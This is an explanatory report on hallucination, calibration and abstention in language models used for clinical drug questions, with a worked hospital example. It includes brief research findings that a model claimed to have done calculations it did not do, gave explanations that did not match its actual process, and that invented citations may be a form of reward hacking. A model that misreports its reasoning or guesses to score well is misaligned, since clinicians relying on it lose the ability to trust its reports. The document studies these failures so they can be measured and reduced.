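# Hallucination, knowledge cutoffs and uncertainty in language models used for high-stakes decisions

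## What a language model's answer is and how it can be wrong

A large language model is a computer program that continues a given text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Doctors, lawyers, bank staff and public officials now ask them questions and use some of the replies when making decisions about other people. A false reply can read as well as a true one. Training also gives a model no information about events after its training data ends, and how confident its wording sounds often has little to do with how often it is right.

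### How the text comes about

A language model writes its answer in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) puts the average token in English at about three quarters of a word. The model uses the question and the reply so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks the token that ends the reply.

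Suppose a nurse asks how long to wait between an antacid and another drug, and the model has so far written "Leave a gap of". It might give "four" a probability of 0.6, "two" 0.3 and all other tokens a combined 0.1 (the numbers are invented). Over many repeats, about six replies in ten will give four hours and three in ten will give two, in equally confident wording. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. Near zero, the model picks the most probable token almost every time. This makes its answers consistent, but they can still be wrong. If "two" has the highest probability and the correct figure is four, the model will give the same wrong answer almost every time.

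Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, measured this variation in drug doses. Between July and September 2025, six investigators gave three cases of antibiotic dosing in patients with failing kidneys to the free versions of six tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians. Each investigator also gave one of the tools the same prompts three times in fresh browser sessions. Between repeats, the recommended daily dose varied by 50% on average for OpenEvidence and by 469% for ChatGPT, measured against the lowest dose recommended (200 mg in one session and 2,000 mg in another would count as 900%). The ranking of the tools deserves little weight, because these are free products from more than a year ago and a single person did the repeats for each. The finding that the same question can produce several different doses is more reliable.

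It is tempting to conclude that the program is a grand autocomplete and that this explains its errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, think the description explains very little. Mathematically, any probability distribution over whole texts breaks down into next-word probabilities:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A language model produces text one token at a time, as people speak one word at a time. This describes how the text comes out, not how much computation goes into each token.

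### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples of text and other material for weeks or months, and adjust the weights so that it predicts what comes next more accurately. The statements in that material are not labeled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly. The model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can later reproduce from its weights without looking anything up. Developers usually publish the date at which the training data ends, called the stated cutoff.

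Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from people's preferences or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, from a check that the result is correct. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the final answer. Developers then combine the model with other components to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines GPT-5, a model, with a chat interface, web access and filters. When a hospital uses such a system, a wrong answer may come from any part of it.

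### Recalled, inferred or guessed

In March 2026, Huang, Sun and colleagues asked five language models 55 questions about HIV drugs, with internet access on (*Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, 2026). ChatGPT-5.2 replied that patients can take the drug ainuovirine with or without food. The reference answer, which two senior pharmacists prepared, requires an empty stomach, because food raises the drug's concentration in the blood, which raises the risk of adverse reactions. The reply doesn't show where the error came from. The model may have reproduced something from training, misread a web page, reasoned by analogy with a similar drug, or filled a gap with the most likely words.

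Finding out which of these happened requires looking inside the model, which researchers can so far do only in part. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports an attempt to do this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When they replaced the Texas representation with a California one, the output changed to Sacramento, so the model had combined two facts rather than reproduced a stored answer. For the sum 36 + 59, one internal path estimated the rough size of the result while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation,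 but the researchers could find no trace of it.

Their method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so failing to find a calculation is weak evidence that none took place. The sum is the more instructive example. A model's explanation of its answer is more text from the same process and need not match how the model reached the answer. A clinician who asks the tool "how did you get this dose?" therefore gets a second answer that also needs checking.

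Sharpton and colleagues go further and write that a model gives "no reliable signal distinguishing accurate output from invention". This seems right about the wording of a reply, but it is probably too strong for the model as a whole. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's internal activations carried information about whether an answer was correct, and other work that used disagreement between repeated answers to judge correctness.

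### Four ways for an answer to be wrong

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or is not supported by the sources given to it. Researchers often separate these two cases. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls conflict with real-world facts a factuality hallucination and conflict with the supplied material a faithfulness hallucination. Other researchers divide hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these schemes overlap and that the field has not settled on one. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* proposes seven categories for medicine alone. Someone who has to check answers about drugs may do better to sort errors into four types, according to what it takes to catch them.

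One kind of error is an invented fact. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* found that several models made up drug names, doses or adverse reactions when answering obscure or detailed questions from China's licensing examination for pharmacists. Models also invent references. Hambrick and colleagues found made-up sources in one of the six Claude answers that cited any, and in one of the three Gemini answers whose citations they could check. Searching a drug reference or a library catalogue exposes these inventions quickly because they aren't listed there.

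A claim that its source does not support is harder to catch, because the source exists and the link works, so someone has to read the source to find the error. In the same dosing study, four of the 14 ChatGPT answers with sources relied on papers that did not fit the patient's age. An answer can also overstate the certainty of its source. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, which concerns guidelines on bowel endoscopy, warns that models may turn a deliberately cautious recommendation into definite advice. For example, if a guideline tells clinicians to consider halving a dose, based on weak evidence, and the reply reads "halve the dose", the reply has added certainty that the guideline does not support.

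The third fault is a statement that was once true but is now out of date. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* describes a test of GPT-4 on five cases of chronic hepatitis B, written so that the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines called for different treatment. The test was run within days of the new guideline's release. GPT-4's recommendations agreed with the new guideline 51% of the time when it relied on what it had learned in training, and 91% of the time when it was given the new document. Five cases are few, and GPT-4 is long out of date. But even a better model can't know the contents of a document published after its training unless it is given the document. A person who checks the answer against the old guideline won't catch the error either.

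The last kind of error is a reasoning error, in which the facts may be correct but the steps between them are wrong. One of the dosing cases concerned a two-year-old weighing 10 kg on continuous dialysis. Claude correctly scaled the machine's flow rate to the child's body surface (8,000 × 0.3 / 1.73, or about 1,390 mL an hour). It then recommended 320–400 mg of meropenem a day and restated this as 13–17 mg per kilogram per hour, when the correct conversion is 1.3–1.7. A nurse who followed the daily figure would give at most half of the 800–1,200 mg that the investigators had drawn from the literature, while following the hourly figure would mean giving more than 3,000 mg a day. A reader can find the conversion error only by redoing the calculation. Such errors may be common: the review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites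 a study by Kim and colleagues that attributed more than 64% of medical hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge, though it cautions that the figure comes from one dataset.

Some dangerous answers contain no false statements. When asked about a missed dose of the HIV drug Biktarvy, ChatGPT advised taking it as soon as possible but left out the 18-hour limit, after which patients should skip the dose. An evaluation that counts only false statements would miss this omission.

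### Confidence and abstention

A confidence score is any number meant to show how likely an answer is to be correct. Calibration is how closely that number matches how often the answers are correct. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a weather forecast, where it should rain on 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

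A score can have either property without the other. Take a tool that is right on 80 questions in 100 and attaches "80%" to every answer. It has perfect calibration and no discrimination, so a pharmacist with time to check 20 answers learns nothing about which 20 to pick. A tool that gives 99% to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one has perfect discrimination, and anyone who takes its numbers at face value will trust the wrong answers far too much. (Both tools are invented.)

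Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its answers to the dosing cases and Copilot in only one of 18, but both matched the literature 69% of the time. Claude sometimes refused to name a dose, and the scoring counted every refusal as a mismatch, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to it. Even so, because Claude gave a caveat with every answer, the caveats could not help a reader tell which answers were wrong.

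Abstention is when a model declines to answer or says that it does not know. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, treats it as a spectrum from a plain "I don't know" to half-answers that disclaim knowledge and then offer a guess. Ignoring abstentions distorts comparisons between models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy across all the questions. But gpt-5-thinking-mini, with a coverage (the share of questions that a system answers) of 48%, was right on about 46% of the questions it answered, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

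### Missing knowledge and open questions

Uncertainty about an answer can be epistemic or aleatoric. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it epistemic when the model lacks the information needed to answer, and aleatoric when the data or the question is random or ambiguous. A model that was not trained on a new drug's label has epistemic uncertainty about the dose, which the label would remove. The label would not help if a clinician asked for "the dose of methotrexate" without naming the disease, because doctors give the drug in low weekly doses for arthritis and on quite different schedules for cancer. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that even a perfect model could not resolve this kind of ambiguity. The model should ask which disease is being treated. In other cases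 the answer varies between patients, and the model should give a range.

Theorists disagree about how far the distinction applies. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, gives the example of a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each predicting one outcome with certainty. If the predictions are opposite, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under a definition that measures disagreement, but near zero under one that counts the remaining candidates. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models. The distinction can still help someone running a tool decide whether another document would resolve the uncertainty or the tool needs to ask the user something.

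### High stakes, and a hospital tool

A decision is high-stakes when errors in it are very harmful, hard to reverse or hard to notice in time. The harm varies greatly with the subject. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. The correctness threshold is the probability of being right above which answering is worth the risk, and it rises with the harm an error would do. Some errors can be reversed, as when a bank reopens a loan application that it wrongly refused, but nobody can take back an infusion. Errors can also be hard to notice in time. An antibiotic dose that is too low may look for days like an infection that is slow to respond. Polished reasoning makes errors even harder to notice, and Hambrick and colleagues suspect that wrong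 answers with equations attached may be more dangerous than no answer.

Drug treatment in a hospital has all of these features, so this report uses an invented hospital as its running example. Clinicians there type questions about doses, interactions and missed doses into a tool. The tool passes each question to a language model that the hospital rents from an outside developer, and can attach pages from the hospital's drug list and guidelines. It then shows an answer with its sources, declines to answer, or refers the question to the duty pharmacist. A clinician makes every decision, and the tool cannot write a prescription. It receives 1,000 questions a week, and the pharmacists have time for 200. If it answered everything and 5% of the answers were wrong, 50 wrong answers a week would reach the wards. These figures are invented.

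The team in charge of the tool first has to understand why models state falsehoods with confidence, because the cause determines which remedies can work. It then measures how often the model is wrong on the hospital's own questions and finds the effective cutoff for each subject, which is the date up to which the model's answers actually reflect the world. Where that date is too early, the team uses retrieval, which means finding documents or live data and adding them to the model's input before it answers, and checks that the model uses them. The team adds a confidence score after retrieval because new documents change the error rate that the score has to track. It tests and corrects the score on cases with known answers, and only then sets the rules for when the tool answers, abstains or refers. Finally, the team designs the screen on which the clinician reads the answer, monitors the tool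 once it is in use, and meets its legal duties.

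## Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Kalai and colleagues try to explain why a model that has not learned a fact often states a specific falsehood instead of replying "I don't know". Their argument, which appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026, is that pretraining produces false statements even if the training text contains none, and that guessing survives later training because the tests developers use to compare models reward it. The first claim is a theorem about an idealised model, but the second is largely about how companies develop models and needs a different kind of evidence.

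### Producing valid text is harder than recognising it

Each plausible text a model might produce is either valid or an error, and the model's error rate is the probability that it produces an error. In a task that looks easier, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid", a program sees one text at a time and has to label it valid or not. Half the texts come from the training data, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random.

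Any language model can serve as such a program, because it gives every text a probability. Let |E| be the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid texts. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and to label it an error otherwise. The theorem then links the two tasks:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The labelling can go wrong in two ways. It can label an error as valid, in which case the model gives that false text a fairly high probability and will sometimes produce it. It can also reject a valid text because the model gives it a low probability. A calibrated model produces low-probability texts about as often as such texts occur in the training data. Valid texts can make up only a little of that output, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

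The correction |V|/|E| comes from this last step. It is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, such as a question about someone's birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. For yes-or-no questions, it is so large that the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice.

The other correction, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. It is the gap between the share of training data and the share of the model's own output to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. This is a weaker requirement than calibrating a confidence score, because only one threshold matters. Pretraining should make δ small. It lowers a number called the loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the training text. If δ were large, multiplying every probability above the threshold by one suitable factor and rescaling the total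 to 1 would lower the loss further, and pretraining should already have found such a simple improvement. The OpenAI preprint reprints measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions that show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

As an example of the theorem, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the labelling rejects every date, including the right one. It is therefore wrong on the valid half of the test and right on the other half, which gives a misclassification rate of 1/2. Since δ is zero, the bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model is in fact wrong 364 times in 365. A model that answers "I don't know" to every such question never errs, which is consistent with the theorem.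 If the training text nearly always gives a date, this model is badly calibrated, so its δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to about zero.

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem replaces the question of what causes these errors with a more familiar question about which statements are hard to classify. Spelling follows rules that a model can learn from examples, so pretrained models seldom misspell words. A person's birthday cannot be worked out from their name, so a model that did not see the date in training has to guess. For facts like this, the number of errors depends on how many the training data leaves out.

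Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of gap, now called the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose the hospital's tool logs 1,000 questions in a week, and 200 of them each concern a pair of drugs that appears in no other question (invented numbers). The estimate is that about 20% of the next questions will concern a pair that is not in the log. Pairs that appear only once could easily have been missed, so their number indicates how many similar pairs were missed.

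Kalai and colleagues apply this to training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. For facts with no pattern, any training method yields, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Their proof uses the fact that training cannot depend on answers the data does not contain. One may as well imagine someone drawing those answers at random after training has finished, so no classifier can do better than a coin toss on them.

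"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The full formula includes corrections that lower this minimum. Assuming perfect calibration, it is about 19% with a billion training examples and about 8% with a million, and with ten thousand the formula gives no minimum above zero. The 20% figure is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections of facts.

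The result uses the once-seen facts only to estimate how much the model never saw, and the model may recall every one of them correctly. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that memorises every answer in the data, abstains as often as the data does on the remaining questions, and otherwise guesses at random. This program is calibrated, and its error rate is no higher than roughly the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much higher.

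It is less clear how far this applies to drug questions. A pharmacologist can often estimate a dose from the drug's class and the patient's kidney function, and a model can learn these patterns too. The bound is a much better fit for items such as the date of a recall or the number of a faulty batch. It also assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, though they expect more errors when it fails. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between errors, singletons and calibration.

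### Why models invent references to papers

Models invent references, as Hambrick and colleagues saw in their dosing study, even though references ought to escape this problem. A paper's title appears on its authors' web pages, in their CVs, on publishers' sites and in other papers' reference lists, so the singleton rate should be low, and a low rate makes the bound uninformative.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores facts such as titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training data would. Statisticians call this approximation error, and it can persist however often a fact appears. Their clearest example is the trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model makes the same predictions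 for both, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

Letter counting is a more recent example. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide most of the letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. The explanation is plausible for references, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it experimentally. The distinction matters considerably in practice, because more mentions of a fact in the training data would fix missing knowledge, but a model that stores references poorly needs to look them up in a real catalogue.

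Models also state falsehoods because they repeat errors in their training text and because they do worse on questions unlike those they were trained on.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training ought to remove these errors, since developers can reward a model for admitting ignorance. The second half of the argument concerns the tests against which they measure progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model's answer has a probability q of being right, then

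expected score of a guess = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, and expected score of "I don't know" = 0

When a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or missing one, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than no answer. Guessing someone's birthday at random scores an average of 1/365 of a point. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want test-setters to state such penalties in the questions.

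"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another language model mark answers out of ten. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair answer with some factual errors and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so even there "I don't know" may score below a partly false answer. When a model can search documents but finds nothing useful, a guess still scores at least as well as admitting that.

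The expected score follows from one line of algebra, but the step from there to the behaviour of actual models is less secure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and finished models by their benchmark results, and so end up with models that guess. This is reasonable, given that the industry advertises its scores. Three of the four authors work or worked at OpenAI, so they know the practice from inside but also have an interest in describing hallucination as a problem of shared tests. Their survey covers only what the tests reward, so it leaves open how much of a model's guessing comes from them.

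### Criticism of the incentive account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the explanation that models state falsehoods because they are rewarded for guessing. It argues that a model "does not choose between answering and not answering", because it can only produce text.

This takes the word "guess" too literally, because the argument about scores does not require the model to deliberate. It requires only that some outputs score higher than others and that developers favour models that produce them. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training can make it more or less probable. The gap in abstention between OpenAI's two models on SimpleQA shows how widely that probability can vary.

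A better test would compare models before and after post-training. Naboulsi (2026) did this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registering his predictions before querying any model. He put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve saved versions of openly available models from three families, ranging from base to fully post-trained. The estimated probability that an answer contained at least one invented citation rose from 4.8% to 56.7% over post-training. Asking for citations raised it from 34% to 74% in post-trained models but lowered it from 9% to under 1% in base models. Asking only for a longer answer had a much smaller effect in the post-trained models, so length does not account for the rise.

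Several details weaken this apparently strong support for the incentive account. Naboulsi predicted that invention would rise most for real but obscure works, where the incentive to invent is strongest, but it did not, either in the original twelve versions or after he added three more. Asking for citations also increased invention in one of the added base models, as it does in post-trained models, from 48% of answers to 72%. Most of the rise had appeared by the end of fine-tuning on example answers, before the stages that reward some outputs over others. Imitating answers that contain references, or following the instruction to cite, could produce the same pattern. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and notes that proof would require changing the reward during training.

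The rates are somewhat uncertain because a language model with web search classified the citations as real or invented, and its searches worked badly for part of the study, which made real works look invented. Only one person checked its labels. Even so, the effect of the prompt is large enough to matter for the hospital. If the team tells the model to cite its sources without giving it any documents to cite, the model may produce more references, including more invented ones.

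### How a model commits to an answer

Researchers can study hallucination through a model's internal computation as well as through benchmarks and training records. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for its mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the method from the Dallas experiment. They strengthen or suppress internal representations, which they call "features".

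When used as a plain text predictor, the model completed a sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unknown name, with "Pickleball". When asked the question as an assistant, it replied with an apology that it could find no record of him. The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in any conversation with a user. An unfamiliar name activates them further, while a familiar one, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress them, and the model answers.

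When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they suppressed these features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball". A hallucination that occurred without such intervention followed the same pattern. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features although the model could not recall a paper of his, and suppressing those features strongly enough eventually made it decline to answer. Whether the model answers therefore appears to depend partly on whether a name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model can recall the fact. If other models work in the same way, a question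 about a rare interaction of a common drug would be a particular concern in a hospital.

These results come from a few selected prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues do not report how often the interventions worked. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. The researchers say their tools give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

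Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, took a similar measurement in ten openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used three sets of 1,000 questions, some answerable and some not. Just before the model wrote its first token, they compared its score for the most likely opening of an answer with its score for the most likely opening of an abstention, such as "Unsure". The difference, which they call the commit-abstain margin, predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

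The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, it was higher for the answerable question 81% of the time on average. Yet it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to typically about 5% of each model's components. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the result.

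To test this, they changed the components directly. The table gives the average error rates when they amplified each group by a factor of up to three.

| Change to the model | Answers to unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Answering components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Amplifying the answering components much more strongly nearly eliminated needless abstention, but the model still answered many unanswerable questions even when the abstention components were amplified a thousandfold. As expected, removing the abstention components led mostly to more answers, with 17.1% of inputs switching from abstaining to answering and 7.8% switching the other way. But removing the answering components also led mostly to more answers, with 31.7% of inputs switching to an answer and 3.4%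 to an abstention. It damaged the model's ability to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, so these components do more than push the model towards an answer.

A small classifier that used the same components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than a decision based on the model's own margin. This is the more encouraging result because it means the models held usable information that their replies did not reflect. However, Nguyen and colleagues studied only questions that have no answer or whose answer is missing from the supplied text, so the result does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a wrong dose for an ordinary drug.

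A single internal signal may not mark every falsehood. Naboulsi trained a detector on the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model. It separated true from false general statements very well but did no better than chance on citations. A detector trained on citations ranked a real citation above an invented one 89% of the time, though it may have partly detected how obscure the cited work was.

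### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that language models will always hallucinate if people use them as general problem solvers. In the paper's formal world, the truth is a function that a computer could calculate, giving the right output for every input. A model hallucinates whenever its output differs from that function's. Such proofs use a diagonal argument. In simplified form, we list all possible models and all possible questions, then define a truth that differs from the first model's output on the first question, from the second model's on the second, and so on, so that every model is wrong on at least one question.

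Because the assumptions are very broad, we can infer little from the conclusion about any particular use. It guarantees that errors exist without giving their frequency, and they may all fall on questions that nobody asks. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki et al., 2025) states this objection in its title. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the truth function gives an answer, because the two differ, although a clinician would not call it one.

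*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* infers from the theorem that models cannot fully correct themselves and need outside help, such as retrieval or human checks. The advice is sensible, but the theorem is an odd reason for it. A model combined with a fixed set of documents is still something a computer can calculate, so the same proof seems to apply to it.

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) makes a narrower but more practical claim. It gives the first form of the singleton bound, which sets a minimum hallucination rate. That version applies only to calibrated models and arbitrary facts, and it does not account for prompts or abstentions. Their later work with Nachum and Zhang adds both, and the bound still holds for a calibrated base model. But developers do not give clinicians such a model, and post-training can break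 the calibration the bound depends on.

The OpenAI preprint argues that a system can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Its example is a question-and-answer database combined with a calculator, which answers what it can look up or compute and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, so hallucination is not inevitable for every system that answers questions. The example is correct but rather trivial, because a narrow system can avoid error by refusing most questions. It doesn't show whether a broad system can tell which questions to refuse. The preprint itself cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data either produces invalid text or cannot produce some valid text.

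OpenAI adds that recognizing the limits of one's knowledge can be easier than answering correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Hospitals usually face the second situation, because a general-purpose model has been trained on some text about almost every drug.

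Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by hallucination and by a model. No theorem here fixes an error rate for a post-trained model that has the hospital's documents and permission to abstain. What the team has to find out is how many good answers it must give up to avoid the bad ones. Suppose the tool would give 50 wrong answers to its 1,000 weekly questions, and a confidence score picks out 200 questions for the pharmacists, including 40 of those 50. Ten wrong answers then remain among the 800 that the tool gives, or 1.25%, and the pharmacists also handle 160 questions that it would have answered correctly. If the score were useless and the 200 were a random selection, 40 wrong answers would remain and the rate would still be 5%. (All these figures are invented.)

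## Measuring how often a model is wrong on the task

The hospital's 50 wrong answers a week are an invented figure, and a real team would have to measure its own. Before counting, the team has to choose what to divide the wrong answers by. The same replies can give an error rate of 21% of all questions, 23% of the questions the model answered, or 70% of the questions it either got wrong or didn't answer.

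### Choosing a denominator

Suppose two models each receive the same 1,000 questions. Model A gives 700 right answers and 210 wrong ones and abstains 90 times. Model B gives 650 right answers and 50 wrong ones and abstains 300 times. (Both models are invented.)

| Figure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 70% | 65% |
| Wrong answers per question asked | wrong ÷ all questions | 21% | 5% |
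| Errors among answers given | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| Errors among non-correct replies | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstentions) | 70% | 14.3% |
| Net score | 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions | 49 | 60 |

Accuracy penalises wrong answers and abstentions equally. That is reasonable when someone will check every answer and a bad one does little harm, such as when a librarian wants ideas for search terms. A clinician who already has an answer on the screen needs to know the share of errors among answers given, which is nearly one in four for model A and one in 14 for model B. The team that runs the tool needs the number of wrong answers per question asked, because this determines how many reach the wards each week (210 from model A and 50 from model B). But model B also leaves 300 questions a week for pharmacists who have time for 200, so the team also has to consider its 70%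 coverage.

The share of errors among replies that are not correct shows how readily a model guesses when it does not have the right answer. This measure helps in choosing a model that should pass hard questions to a search engine or a person, but it is a poor guide to how often users see errors. A model with 950 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 10 abstentions would have a rate of 80%, worse than model A's, although only 4% of its replies would be wrong.

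The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. If it subtracts k points instead, model A scores 700 − 210k and model B scores 650 − 50k. The scores are equal when k is about 0.31, so model A is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about a third as much harm as a right answer does good. For most drug questions, k should be well above 1. At k = 9, model A scores −1,190 and model B scores 200.

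### AA-Omniscience

Some of the best-known "hallucination rates" come from AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of recalled facts run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A program running on GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. It rewrote or dropped questions that were ambiguous or depended on one particular document, and the researchers used trial runs on many models to keep the set difficult. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name or a number. The models being tested have no web access or documents, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

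A second model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of each,

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is therefore the share of errors among non-correct replies, and right answers do not enter into it at all.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26% and an accuracy of 16%. These figures imply that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, so more than half of its definite answers were false.

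A model that abstained from every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. This would lift useful models above one that always abstains, but it would also make guessing worthwhile whenever a model had more than a one-in-three chance of being right, and a hospital would want a penalty larger than one point.

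*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate covers only the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 failed to answer correctly. It gave a wrong answer to 86% of those, which is 37% of all questions. Results published a day later on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page give it a net score of 20, which agrees with 57 − 37.

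The table uses the same arithmetic to add a comparison with two rival models, Gemini and Claude. Their accuracy and the entire last column are calculated from the other published figures, excluding partly correct answers.

| Model, April 2026 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 20 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 33 | 29% |
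| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 36% | 26 | 30% |

GPT-5.5 was wrong most often, but by a much smaller margin than its hallucination rate suggests. Claude's hallucination rate was 14 points lower than Gemini's, yet errors were about equally common in their answers because Gemini answered more questions correctly.

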